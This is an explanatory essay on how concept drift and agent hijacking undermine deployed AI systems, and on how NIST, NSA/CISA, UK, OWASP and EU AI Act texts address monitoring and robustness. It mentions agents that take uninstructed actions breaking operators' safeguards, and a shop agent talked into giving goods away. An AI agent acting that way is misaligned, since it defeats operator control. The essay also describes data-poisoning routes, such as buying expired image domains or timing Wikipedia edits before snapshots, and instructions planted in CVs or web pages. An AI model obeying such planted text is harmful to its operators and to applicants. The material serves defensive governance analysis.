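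A fixed test set that the owner collected and verified before any attack shows whether an update has made the model worse at what it used to do well. However, it can't reveal a hidden pattern that none of its cases contain, and it becomes outdated. For example, a model that has correctly learned a new tax law will do worse on cases labelled under the old one. The owner therefore also needs a small, recent random sample with labels that its own staff have verified. If the new version does better on the recent sample but worse on the old set, someone should be able to explain why before approving it.

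Trusted old data can also help during training. In Hu and Duan's tests, a method that mixed clean examples from earlier batches into each update withstood occasional attacks better than a standard method without them. It did worse when the attacker added carefully chosen noise to many batches, so clean examples are only a partial defence.

Staged release begins with a silent trial, in which the new version processes live cases but nobody acts on its outputs. Solozobov describes this as standard practice at large payment processors. *DEPLOYR* (2023) reports silent trials of 12 models that predict laboratory results. Their AUC was generally several percentage points lower than on past data, partly because some information in the hospital's database was not available in time for live predictions. Testing on old records would not have revealed this problem. After the silent trial, the owner can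 use the new version for a small share of cases before extending it to the rest. Makers of medical devices can sometimes agree on planned changes with a regulator in advance.

A digital signature lets the owner check that the model in use is the exact file somebody approved. It does not show that the approved model was sound, and it gives no protection if an attacker steals the signing key. It may also be impossible to approve and deploy the same file. The Scottish developers, for example, could not take their trained model out of its secure environment because it might have leaked patient data. They rebuilt the data processing elsewhere until its output matched, trained the model again and compared the two versions' performance. A signature on the original would not have covered the retrained model that doctors used.

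Rollback returns the system to an earlier version without waiting for it to unlearn false data. In the fraud example, a bank with w = 0.05 could restore its old 10% estimate at once instead of waiting 14 weeks to resume flagging. But after real drift, rollback only brings back a stale model. The owner also has to keep a record of which data went into each version and remove the poisoned cases, or the next retraining will use them again. Similarly, restoring an AI agent's original model will not delete an instruction that an attacker planted in its saved notes.

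## Why governance frameworks ask for resilience to both

Checking labels, restricting an agent's permissions and testing every update take the owner's time and money, while many of the benefits go to other people. Governance frameworks are the laws, standards and official guidance on how organisations should manage AI. Under these frameworks, owners should keep checking a system after its approval, but most are advisory, and few mention both concept drift and hijacking by name.

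### The argument for duties after approval

The case for such duties has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Approval rests on tests made at one time.
2. Drift and hijacking can make those tests out of date without a visible fault.
3. The people harmed usually cannot detect this.
4. The operator may gain by not looking.
5. Somebody should therefore have a duty to keep checking after approval.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, supports the first premise. It warns that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those in real use, and that some risks grow as a system adapts. A model's error rate depends on the cases it receives, so a single round of tests may not predict its error rate in use.

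The first premise is weaker when owners replace their models frequently. A company that retrains its spam filter every week has no approved version for long, so in effect it approves a procedure for making and testing new versions. That procedure can also become outdated, for instance if its test set lacks the kinds of spam that people now send.

The second premise is only that tests can become outdated. The earlier cases of drift and hijacking support it, but how much it matters varies. The performance of the sepsis model trained on records from 2008–2010 declined only modestly, and a hospital might have approved it even with its later error rate. The premise justifies checking a system, but not withdrawing it whenever its data change.

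The third premise holds because detecting drift takes many cases and each person has only one. In the payment-fraud example, a detector needed about 10,000 labelled payments. A wrongly rejected loan applicant cannot tell whether the model made the kind of error its approvers expected or has started making new kinds. Fraud victims notice the missing money, but not that the bank's model now misses four times as many frauds. The nurses at Michigan did notice a change, but they saw many patients, and the model was raising too many alerts, which is easier to notice than too few.

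People outside the organisation may therefore depend on the operator to tell them about an incident. The NIST framework recommends channels for affected people to report problems and appeal, but these help only with harms that people can recognise.

### Who gains by not looking

The fourth premise depends on who bears the harm. Suppose monitoring a lending model costs £50,000 a year. Each year there is a 20% chance that the model develops a fault, and monitoring would then prevent £1 million of harm. The expected benefit is £200,000, so monitoring is worth its cost. But if the lender bears only a tenth of the harm, its own expected benefit is £20,000, and it is £30,000 better off not monitoring. It has a financial reason to monitor only if it bears more than a quarter of the harm.

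A bank that refunds defrauded customers bears most of the cost of missed fraud, so it has good reason to watch for fraud its model misses. It has less reason to check whether the model has started blocking more honest payments, because much of that harm falls on customers.

A duty to report faults could by itself make the problem worse, since an operator that never looks for faults has none to report. This is a reason to require monitoring as well.

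There is little direct evidence that operators avoid looking. In the review cited by Dolin and colleagues, only 9% of registered AI healthcare tools had a surveillance plan, which could reflect avoidance but could also reflect a shortage of labels, staff or expertise. *The AI RMF Does not Address Common Needs*, the practitioners' comment on a draft of the NIST framework, complains that Microsoft and OpenAI took months to respond to a warning that their Codex model was recommending insecure code. That delay is not evidence that they decided to avoid looking.

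Even if all four premises hold, they don't show that the law must impose the duty, or how often anyone should check. There are three obvious alternatives:

- **Contracts.** A hospital could require its supplier to monitor a model and share the results. A patient or loan applicant has no such bargaining power.
- **Liability.** Courts could make operators pay for more of the harm, which would change the sum above. But people rarely sue over a harm they do not know about, so the third premise weakens this option.
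- **Expiring approvals.** A regulator could require new tests every year. This would catch much slow drift, but would miss a sudden change in the second month. It would also do little against hijackers, who can change their methods within days.

### Is drift just ordinary maintenance?

Companies that depend on machine learning were managing drift long before governance frameworks existed. According to the practitioners' comment, most data scientists probably spend their time retraining and improving models because of drift. A malware model, for example, needs 99.99% accuracy to be usable, because otherwise its false alarms overwhelm security analysts. For companies that already manage drift, a new legal duty might add only paperwork.

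This objection is good when an operator learns of its errors quickly and bears their consequences, because the fourth premise then fails. It is weaker for a lender that waits months for labels or a hospital that never collects them. Maintenance also needs to be checked, because each retraining produces a version that nobody has approved.

The comment does not oppose duties after approval. It complains that NIST had ignored what careful companies already do, and asks for four additions:

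- a guaranteed time within which the organisation responds to a reported problem
- an external audit of the model and of the way the organisation monitors it
- performance figures tracked over time
- a scheduled lifecycle for each model, which it calls uncommon in software development but "essential for ML"

### Do vague duties only produce paperwork?

The NIST framework recommends that organisations monitor a system's "functionality and behavior" in production, and that they evaluate and document its security and resilience. It does not specify what to measure, how often, or how large a loss of accuracy is acceptable, and it expressly leaves tolerance for risk to each organisation. A company could therefore claim to follow the framework even if nobody reads the monitoring results.

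The practitioners had similarly predicted that companies would evaluate their systems only once unless NIST explicitly asked for tracking over time. They also expected companies to copy NIST's list of characteristics instead of identifying their own risks. They thought assessing a malware model for bias and privacy would waste effort.

In its published framework, NIST asks organisations to track risks "regularly" and warns that the actions it lists are not a checklist. But NIST left evaluating the framework's effectiveness for the future, so it offered no evidence that following the framework makes systems more trustworthy.

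A duty can be much more precise than this. The bank in the fraud example could promise to check 2,000 payments a week, chosen at random from those its model had passed. If staff found 10 or more frauds, a named manager would have to review the model within two days.

| | Expected frauds among 2,000 passed payments | Chance of finding 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new fraud method | About 4 | About 1% |
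| After it | About 17 | About 97% |

The bank would get a false alarm about once every 80 weeks and would probably detect the new method in the first weekly sample that reflected it. This assumes that staff can recognise fraud when they check a payment, perhaps by calling the customer. An auditor could verify that the bank had drawn the samples and that the manager had acted.

No national framework could set such numbers for every system, but it could require each organisation to choose its own before deployment, explain them and let an outsider check the results. NIST asks organisations to record the risks they will not or cannot measure, and an auditor could use that record to see where, for example, labels are missing.

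### Is drift a security matter?

Six security and law-enforcement agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand included data drift in their joint guidance, even though ordinary drift involves no attacker. NSA, CISA, FBI and partners' *AI Data Security* (2025) names three main risks to the data behind AI systems: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and data drift. The guidance is advisory and mainly addresses organisations that use AI in their daily work, including defence contractors, government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.

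Two of its examples show how drift can weaken security without an attack on the model. In one, an antivirus product encounters a type of malware that was not in its model's training data. In the other, two companies merge and their employees start to use data in new ways, which an AI system wrongly flags as a threat. The second example is concept drift, because the correct label for the same pattern of access has changed. The guidance defines data drift as a change in inputs, but its use of the term also covers concept drift, because it lists changes in "how inputs and outputs are related" among the causes.

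Security staff also need to know about drift to recognise an attack. The NSA, CISA, the FBI and partner agencies call it crucial to distinguish drift from data poisoning. They advise that gradual changes are more likely to indicate drift, while abrupt and dramatic ones are more likely to indicate an attack.

The test is useful for deciding what to investigate, but not for deciding what happened. Drift can also be abrupt, as in the guidance's example of a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres. It also matters how often drift and attacks occur relative to each other. Suppose an organisation experiences 100 episodes of drift for every 5 attacks, and that 20% of the drift episodes but 80% of the attacks are abrupt.

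| | Drift | Attacks | Share that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt changes | 20 | 4 | 17% |
| Gradual changes | 80 | 1 | 1% |

An abrupt change is much more likely than a gradual one to be an attack, but five out of six abrupt changes are still drift. A patient attacker can also poison data slowly so that the change looks gradual. In the earlier bank example, with a low weight on new data, the estimate would fall by only half a percentage point in the first week of such an attack.

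The guidance recommends regular retraining on recent data, but this can let in poisoned data. It therefore recommends that organisations protect new data and user feedback to the same standard as the original training data, and clean the data before every round of training.

Poisoning is a practical threat partly because it can be cheap. Some public datasets consist of links to images on other people's websites. When a website's address expires, an attacker can buy it and replace the images. According to the guidance, about $1,000 is often enough to control a harmful share of a dataset, and sometimes $60 is. An attacker can also edit Wikipedia shortly before it takes one of its twice-monthly snapshots. The guidance suggests freezing edits until someone has reviewed them, or processing pages in a random order. Both measures force the attacker to keep false data in place for longer, much as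 a slow-learning model does.

Treating drift as a security matter could lead organisations to choose the wrong remedy. The practitioners' comment says that training a model to resist deliberately altered inputs makes it less accurate, and can even help attackers find a way past it sooner. It claims that medical device makers, which it does not name, were already using such training to comply with NIST's draft and the planned EU law, and warns that this could cause misdiagnoses. NIST acknowledges in the published framework that accuracy and robustness can be in tension. A hospital may need to monitor for both drift and attacks, but this kind of training would not help a model when the hospital's patients have changed.

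### "Secure and resilient" in the NIST framework

The NIST framework includes "secure and resilient" among its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. It defines a system as resilient if it can withstand unexpected adverse events or unexpected changes in its environment or use, or if it can keep its functions through such changes and degrade "safely and gracefully" when necessary. This definition covers hijacking, which is an adverse event, and drift, which is a change in the environment that can happen without an attacker.

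The framework's next paragraph defines resilience more narrowly, as the ability to return to normal after an adverse event, and treats it as one part of security, which also includes avoiding and responding to attacks. A reader who started there could conclude that resilience concerns only attacks and accidents. The framework lists altered inputs, data poisoning and the theft of models or data as security problems, but not instructions planted in material that an agent reads.

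In their comment on the draft, the practitioners called drift and monitoring "almost non-existent in the main document". The closest passage they found warned that training data may become "stale or outdated". That passage also appears in the published version, in an appendix on how AI risks differ from those of other software, which adds that AI systems may need more frequent maintenance because of "data, model, or concept drift". The executive summary notes, without using the word "drift", that data can change over time in ways that affect how a system works.

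The complaint about monitoring applies less to the published framework, which has recommendations for all four parts of resilience. To withstand disturbances, a system should be able to fail safely when it operates beyond the limits of its knowledge. For detection, organisations should compare its actual performance in use with its intended performance. For containment, they should assign people to switch off a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use. For recovery, they should have plans for responding to incidents and managing changes.

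The recommendation on switching systems off would apply equally to a model that drift has made inaccurate and to a hijacked agent, so an operator could act before knowing the cause.

Two older European guides are more explicit about change over time. Leslie's 2019 guide lists both concept drift and attacks as safety hazards, in separate subsections. The AI assessment catalogue published by Germany's Fraunhofer institute IAIS in 2021 has a separate risk area for changes during operation, called "control of dynamics", which it repeats under several headings, including reliability and fairness. An assessor who reads only the chapter on fairness must therefore still consider whether a fair system could become unfair. The repetition also makes the assessment longer.

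### How "hijacking" entered official language

CAISI, the AI centre within NIST, used the term "agent hijacking" in the January 2025 account of its experiments. A year later, the term appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which CAISI issued on 8 January, stated that agents "may be susceptible to hijacking, backdoor attacks, and other exploits" and cited CAISI's experiments as evidence.

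The request divided the risks into three groups:

- attacks during training or use, including indirect prompt injection and data poisoning
- models in which somebody has deliberately placed a backdoor
- uncompromised models that nonetheless threaten security, for example by pursuing the wrong objectives

Agent hijacking belongs in the first group, and agents that overreach without an attacker belong in the third. The request covered only agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves, not ordinary chatbots. Several of its questions were about the period after deployment, including how to detect incidents, update agents and reverse their unwanted actions. The request did not mention drift, although an agent's tools and the websites it uses can change after testing.

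A request for information imposes no duties. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, described this one as part of the Trump administration's effort to move NIST's AI work away from existential risk and towards security practices and measurement. The government had already renamed the AI Safety Institute CAISI in 2025. The request also gave an economic reason to act, namely that security problems could slow the adoption of agents.

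Adoption is also the main theme of the programme that followed in February. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* set out three strands of work: industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agent security and identity. According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the programme will produce "voluntary guidelines" and security evaluations that consumers can use to compare agents. Neither page uses the word "hijacking".

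*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents that agents bring new threats and that these threats discourage adoption. Respondents also thought established cybersecurity practices remained relevant but needed adapting. They wanted the government to provide guidance, promote standards and help organisations share information.

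Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found a consensus among respondents that indirect prompt injection was the greatest threat and that defences within the model were not enough. Several respondents, including Perplexity and CrowdStrike, called for at least one deterministic safeguard, one that does not depend on a model's judgement. Respondents also preferred adding to existing frameworks over creating a new one. Many of them build agents or sell security products, so they have an interest in how the government regulates agents, but their view of model-level defences is consistent with the adaptive tests, in which attackers still hijacked the strongest models.

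### When official definitions separate hijacking from other failures

A later document, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), sharply distinguishes hijacking from overreach and gives voluntary advice on agents that break the limits set by their operators. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that a recent executive order directed agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". CAISI has also changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

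The document defines a "control incident" as significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise its operator's rules or safeguards. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action, so the definition excludes hijacking. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out that an agent acting on a planted prompt counts as instructed under this definition. It adds that the system is the target in an ordinary cybersecurity incident but the source of the harm in a control incident.

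A hijacked agent is both, because the attacker targets the agent and the agent then harms someone else. The definition helps analysts compare causes after an investigation. Operators seldom know the cause when an incident begins, however, because hijacking and overreach can look the same in a log. In either case, the operator should stop the agent and preserve the evidence. If an organisation used the definition to decide which team should respond, it would have to complete part of the investigation before it could assign a team.

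### Which texts bind and which words they use

Guidance from other governments also covers parts of the problem. The UK's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI (2025) asks operators to analyse logs for unexpected behaviour over time, and gives data drift and data poisoning as possible causes. China's AI Safety Governance Framework (2024) lists changing environments and malicious interference together as reasons a system may lack robustness. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI (2026) advises organisations to limit what agents can access and to keep monitoring them after deployment.

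In December 2025, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published a list of ten security risks for AI agents. The first is "Agent Goal Hijack". None of the ten is about drift, as one would expect of a security list.

| Text | How it describes drift | How it describes hijacking or related attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Leslie's guide | "Concept drift" | Adversarial attacks and data poisoning |
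| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | "Data, model, or concept drift", in an appendix | Altered inputs and data poisoning |
| China's framework | Changing environments | Malicious interference |
| UK code of practice | "Data drift" | Data poisoning and indirect prompt injection |
| NSA, CISA, FBI and partners | "Data drift" | Maliciously modified data |
| OWASP's list for agents | No separate entry | "Agent Goal Hijack" |
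| NIST's request for information | Not mentioned | "Hijacking" and indirect prompt injection |

NIST has used both terms, but in separate documents published three years apart. Its report on monitoring deployed systems (NIST, 2026) again gives drift as a reason to monitor. The wording differs partly because the older texts predate the widespread use of agents, and partly because the texts have different authors and audiences. "Concept drift" comes from machine learning research, while "hijacking" comes from computer security.

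The wording can affect how an organisation divides its work. If data scientists handle drift and a security team handles hijacking, false data that look like drift may reach only the data scientists, who would probably retrain the model on those data. The joint data guidance is the most useful of these texts on this point, despite its crude test, because people who follow it when monitoring a model have to consider both explanations.

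None of the texts in the table is legally binding, but they can still influence what organisations do. In their comment, the practitioners predicted that companies would treat NIST's voluntary recommendations as best practice. A customer can also make a voluntary standard binding on a supplier by writing it into their contract. The EU AI Act, by contrast, is law, and its Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their lifecycle.

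## What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act regulates AI much as EU safety law regulates products such as lifts and toys. Before putting a high-risk AI system on the market, the provider (the organisation that develops it) must complete a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements. These include the Article 15 requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which will first apply on 2 December 2027. Some other duties fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

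A system is high-risk if Annex III of the Act lists its purpose, such as recruitment or assessing people's creditworthiness. It can also be high-risk if it is part of a regulated product or is itself one, as some medical software is. Annex III expressly excludes fraud detection, so a bank's lending model would be high-risk but its payment-fraud model would not. Cline's issue-sorting agent would not be high-risk either. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, note that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk.

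### Where drift fits in Article 15

The European Commission's *Article 15* gives the official text, which mentions neither concept drift nor hijacking.

| Paragraph | Requirement | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the lifecycle | Drift |
| 2 | The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and ways to measure performance | Both |
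| 3 | The provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use | Drift, because this gives a figure to compare with |
| 4 | Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and providers must deal with feedback loops | Drift, though the fit is doubtful |
| 5 | Systems must be resilient to outsiders who try to alter them | Hijacking |

Paragraph 1 is the firmest basis for a duty to deal with drift because it concerns performance, whatever the cause of a decline. A model whose accuracy falls from 93% to 85% has not performed consistently, whether the software or the world has changed. However, the paragraph requires providers to design and develop systems to perform consistently, and a provider could argue that it did so by building in good monitoring and regular retraining, even if a pandemic then made the model inaccurate for a few weeks.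 That reading seems reasonable, since no design can guarantee accuracy through every change. The word "appropriate" also leaves open how far accuracy may fall.

Paragraph 4 covers errors, faults or inconsistencies "within the system or the environment in which the system operates". It is unclear whether this includes changes in the world. If a data feed switches from miles to kilometres, the data are plainly inconsistent, but a new disease or a revised tax law is not an error or a fault, and calling it an inconsistency stretches the word. One argument for the wider reading is that recital 75, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, adds "unexpected situations" to the list, as *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) notes. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties.

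Whether paragraph 4 covers drift matters because it sets a higher standard than paragraph 1: "as resilient as possible" instead of "appropriate". Paragraph 4 also suggests backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. The Commission's short summary of the article leaves out the reference to the environment, which is the wording that best supports applying paragraph 4 to drift.

Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, take the wider view, describing Article 15 as covering risks from data drift. They include drift detection in their list of compliance checks. They took this check from a manual for AI auditors, so it indicates what an auditor may look for, not how a court would interpret the article. The check is whether the provider monitors changes in the data's distribution. A provider could pass by monitoring only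 inputs, which would miss some concept drift.

Paragraph 4 also requires providers of systems that "continue to learn" after sale to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The lending model described earlier had this kind of feedback loop, since it caused some of the defaults it predicted. Recital 128 describes continued learning as automatic adaptation, so the rule may not cover a model that staff retrain by hand, even though such a model can develop the same feedback loop.

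### Where hijacking fits

Paragraph 5 requires resilience against "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. The word "use" is important for model hijacking because this attack hardly changes a model's original outputs. Agent hijacking alters the outputs, including the agent's tool calls.

The paragraph also requires measures, where appropriate, to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" several kinds of attack. These measures largely correspond to withstanding, detecting, containing and recovering. The listed attacks include data poisoning, which is how the original model-hijacking attack works, but not instructions planted in an email or web page. The closest item is inputs designed to make a model "make a mistake", which describes altered images better than planted instructions. This omission probably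 matters little, because the general duty at the start of the paragraph is not limited to the listed attacks.

If a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV telling the hiring system to rank it first, paragraph 5 should apply, because the employer invited the applicant to send a CV but not to alter the ranking. It is less clear that paragraph 5 applies when applicants learn which keywords raise their ranking and rewrite their CVs to match. They also affect the system's performance, but they use no hidden instructions, and the result looks like ordinary drift.

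It is unclear whether paragraph 5 covers manipulation by a system's own users, who may not count as "unauthorised third parties". Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small office shop, and employees talked it into steep discounts. A later version lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal and gave away a PlayStation 5. A shop is not high-risk, but users could manipulate a high-risk agent in the same way. Paragraph 5 does not cover agents that overreach without an attacker, so a regulator would have to rely on paragraphs 1 and 4.

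A provider may also be able to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements through the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general security law for digital products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It left Article 15 unchanged but added a reference to the Cyber Resilience Act, so that a high-risk system meeting certain conditions in that law counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements. A recital limits this to requirements covered by the provider's formal declaration under that law, so a declaration covering only conventional software flaws should not be enough for an agent that reads strangers' emails.

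### The supporting duties

Article 15 describes how a system should perform, while other articles require the provider to look for problems and act on them.

**Risk management (Article 9).** The provider must identify foreseeable risks, take measures against them and keep reviewing both throughout the system's life. It must test the system against metrics and probability thresholds it has set in advance. For a hiring system, the risks would include changes in the skills employers need and instructions hidden in CVs.

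Article 12 requires that the system be able to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor its operation. These logs can help an investigator trace a hijack. They are less useful for detecting concept drift, because they do not show whether an applicant would have done the job well. The Act requires providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a suitable period of at least six months. If an employer judges recruits after a year, a provider that deletes its logs after six months can no longer compare the model's rankings with the employer's judgments.

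**Post-market monitoring (Article 72).** The provider must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check that the system still complies with the Act. This is the clearest duty to look for drift, because it applies even if nobody suspects a problem. The provider must include a monitoring plan in the system's technical documentation, but the article does not specify how often the provider must check the system or how many cases it must examine. Deployers hold much of the necessary information, and they must monitor the system according to its instructions and inform the provider where relevant.

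Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider generally has 15 days to report after becoming aware of an incident, but only 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure.

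Drift may never lead to a serious incident report, because it often harms many people slightly. If a hiring model starts rejecting 5% more qualified applicants from every group, that may not count as a serious incident. But if most of the additional applicants it rejects are women, the provider may have to report a breach of discrimination law. The provider would probably also have to report a hijacked agent that sent applicants' CVs to a stranger, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU.

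### When a change requires a new assessment

A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. Article 3(23) defines the term, and its definition amounts to three questions:

1. Has the system changed since it went on the market? If only the world has changed, there is no modification.
2. Did the provider foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment? If so, the modification is not substantial.
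3. Does the change affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements, or alter its intended purpose? If it does either, the modification is substantial.

Article 43 confirms the exception for planned changes in systems that continue to learn. The provider must have decided on the changes at the time of the initial assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires a detailed description of the changes, including how the provider will keep the system compliant, so a promise to "retrain when necessary" would not be enough. The exception removes only the need for a new assessment, and the provider is still in breach of Article 15 if a planned update makes the system inaccurate.

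Under the Act, a model that drifts never needs a new assessment if nobody updates it, however inaccurate it becomes, but an update to correct the drift might require one. Article 20 partly makes up for this by requiring providers to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system they have reason to think no longer complies.

Small updates, like slow drift, can also add up unnoticed if the provider compares each version only with the previous one. The definition refers to the initial conformity assessment, which suggests that the provider should compare each version with the one it originally assessed.

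For hiring and most other Annex III purposes, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. A new assessment therefore requires more testing and paperwork, but the provider does not have to wait for an outside body. Self-assessment also means that the provider is the first to judge whether its own update is a substantial modification.

### A hiring model retrained each month

Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues note in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) that Annex III covers systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. Such a system may still be covered when a recruiter makes the final decision. According to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), the Commission's draft guidance focuses on how much influence the system actually has.

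Suppose a provider plans to retrain its model every month on the latest 12 months of data, keeping the same inputs and model type. The provider will release a new version only if it finds at least 85% of the qualified applicants in a test set labelled by recruiters, and does about equally well for men and women. The table shows how the definition would probably apply.

| Event | New assessment? | Reason |
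|---|---|---|
| The monthly version passes the tests | No | The provider planned the change |
| The provider releases a version that failed | Probably | The plan excluded it, and it may not comply |
| The provider adds video interviews as an input | Probably | This is unplanned and could affect accuracy |
| The provider sells the model for choosing whom to dismiss | Yes | The intended purpose has changed |
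| Employers need new skills, but nobody retrains the model | No | The system has not changed, though it may now breach Article 15 |

A model that staff retrain each month may or may not count as one that "continues to learn", but the plan should protect the provider either way, because the general definition also excludes planned changes. The plan should also say how the provider will keep the test set up to date, for example by adding a recent sample to the original set and setting a minimum result for each.

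The plan may not cover changes made by a supplier. Many hiring systems use another company's language model to read CVs, and if the supplier replaces that model, the rankings could change without any retraining. Punzi and colleagues explain that the provider of the hiring system remains responsible for compliance even if it lacks the necessary technical information. The Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The provider could use this agreement to require notice of any new version, then repeat its release tests before switching.

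### An agent whose tools change

Nannini and colleagues also class recruitment agents as high-risk. Such an agent might screen CVs, book interviews through a calendar service and email applicants. Its tools could change in several ways.

If the calendar service renames a command, the agent may stop booking interviews. Article 15(4) fits this case well because it mentions faults that arise from interaction with other systems. The agent has not changed, so it needs no new assessment, and a small repair that restores the old behaviour should not require one either.

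If the provider adds a web browser so that the agent can look at applicants' websites, anyone with a website can plant instructions for the agent to read. The change affects cybersecurity, so it is probably a substantial modification unless the provider had planned and assessed it. If a deployer connects the agent to its own payroll system and this is a substantial modification, the deployer legally becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. Under the Digital Omnibus, the original provider must then share technical documentation, known limitations and ways the system can fail.

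An agent's behaviour can also change through the notes it keeps, even if nobody decides to change it. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its provider cannot trace such changes. The agent may still be working well, but without a way to trace changes, the provider cannot show this or tell whether its behaviour has moved beyond what the original assessment covered. Saving each version of the notes and regularly repeating a fixed set of tasks would help the provider do both.

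Nannini and colleagues also want software outside the language model to enforce an agent's permissions. This would make planned changes easier to define, because a provider could assess the agent with a fixed list of tools and spending limits and treat any change within them as planned. The provider could not list every web page the agent might read, so it would still need to test how the agent handles instructions planted there.

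Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes a system has clear boundaries when it is put into use, fairly stable risks and clearly divided responsibilities. The recruitment agent fits none of these assumptions well, because other companies run its tools and its customers can add more tools.

### Is the robustness requirement too vague?

Tamponi and colleagues object that Article 15 sets general aims without metrics or acceptable limits. They argue that a claim of robustness means little unless it specifies which aspect of performance should stay stable, and under which disturbances. For example, a shop trying to catch shoplifters may accept false alarms, and a video filter for children should let very little harmful material through even if it also blocks harmless videos.

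In the payment-fraud example, a provider that had declared only overall accuracy could have claimed that its model performed consistently, even though it missed four times as many frauds.

The lack of a single threshold is easier to defend, because Article 9 requires providers to set their own thresholds before testing. A provider can still choose an easy target, though it has some incentive to avoid this because customers will see the declared accuracy and can compare it with that of competing products. This incentive is limited because customers can compare only what providers choose to measure, and because the applicants a hiring model rejects are not the ones who buy it.

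Declared accuracy is even less informative for agents. Gardhouse and colleagues consider accuracy, consistency and robustness poor measures of an agent's performance, although robustness comes closest to what matters. The second version of the shop agent did much better in Anthropic's offices than at the newspaper, so a figure from one place would have poorly predicted its performance in the other.

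### Which system did the provider assess?

In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) asks when a changing system legally remains the same system. In his example, a hospital uses a model to decide which emergency patients to treat first. After an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month and adds fairness limits and a new kind of explanation. The hospital's engineers make further changes that the provider does not oversee. Accuracy stays stable and the provider insists that the system is the same, but many doctors think it needs a full new assessment.

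Ferrario proposes that a system remains the same if it keeps the same function, the same set of properties its provider has committed to (such as accuracy and fairness), and the same overall level of trustworthiness. By this test, the hospital has a new system unless the provider had planned the changes. The test usefully shows that stable accuracy alone does not make it the same system. But if the overall level must stay exactly the same, almost any retraining would create a new system, and allowing some variation brings back the problem of setting a threshold. Combining many properties into one level could also hide a serious decline in one of them. Ferrario offers the test as a conceptual aid, not a validated compliance procedure.

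The Act's definition of substantial modification addresses how a system changes over time. Ferrario's stronger criticism is that the Act has no test of its own for whether two copies are the same system. In his example, a provider has sold licences to 12 healthcare institutions. If each copy learns from local patients, the copies will diverge, and a good monitoring result at one hospital may be little evidence of how the others perform.

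### Will standards supply the detail?

The Act deliberately leaves technical detail to harmonised standards, which is the usual reply to complaints that it is vague. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request. If a provider follows a standard whose reference the Commission has published in the Official Journal, its system is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers.

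The standards are late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated on 21 October 2026, the Commission requested them in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), from 2 December, identifies the published standard as EN 18286, which covers providers' quality management under Article 17. The standard can help a provider organise its testing, but it creates no presumption that a system satisfies Article 15.

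The drafts on accuracy and robustness are separate from those on cybersecurity. Nannini and colleagues report that none had reached public consultation in early 2026. They add that recent research classifying attacks on agents appeared too late to be included in the cybersecurity drafts they examined. Later versions could still include it.

Tamponi and colleagues doubt that general standards can be specific enough for such different systems, an objection that might remain even after the standards are finished. They propose adding standards for particular fields and a shared collection of tests that providers can update. Such a collection would suit drift and hijacking, which change faster than formal standards, but somebody would have to check the tests that providers submitted.

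Who writes the standards is also contentious. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that industry involvement could weaken the rules for agents. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to address the lack of transparency in how the standards are developed.

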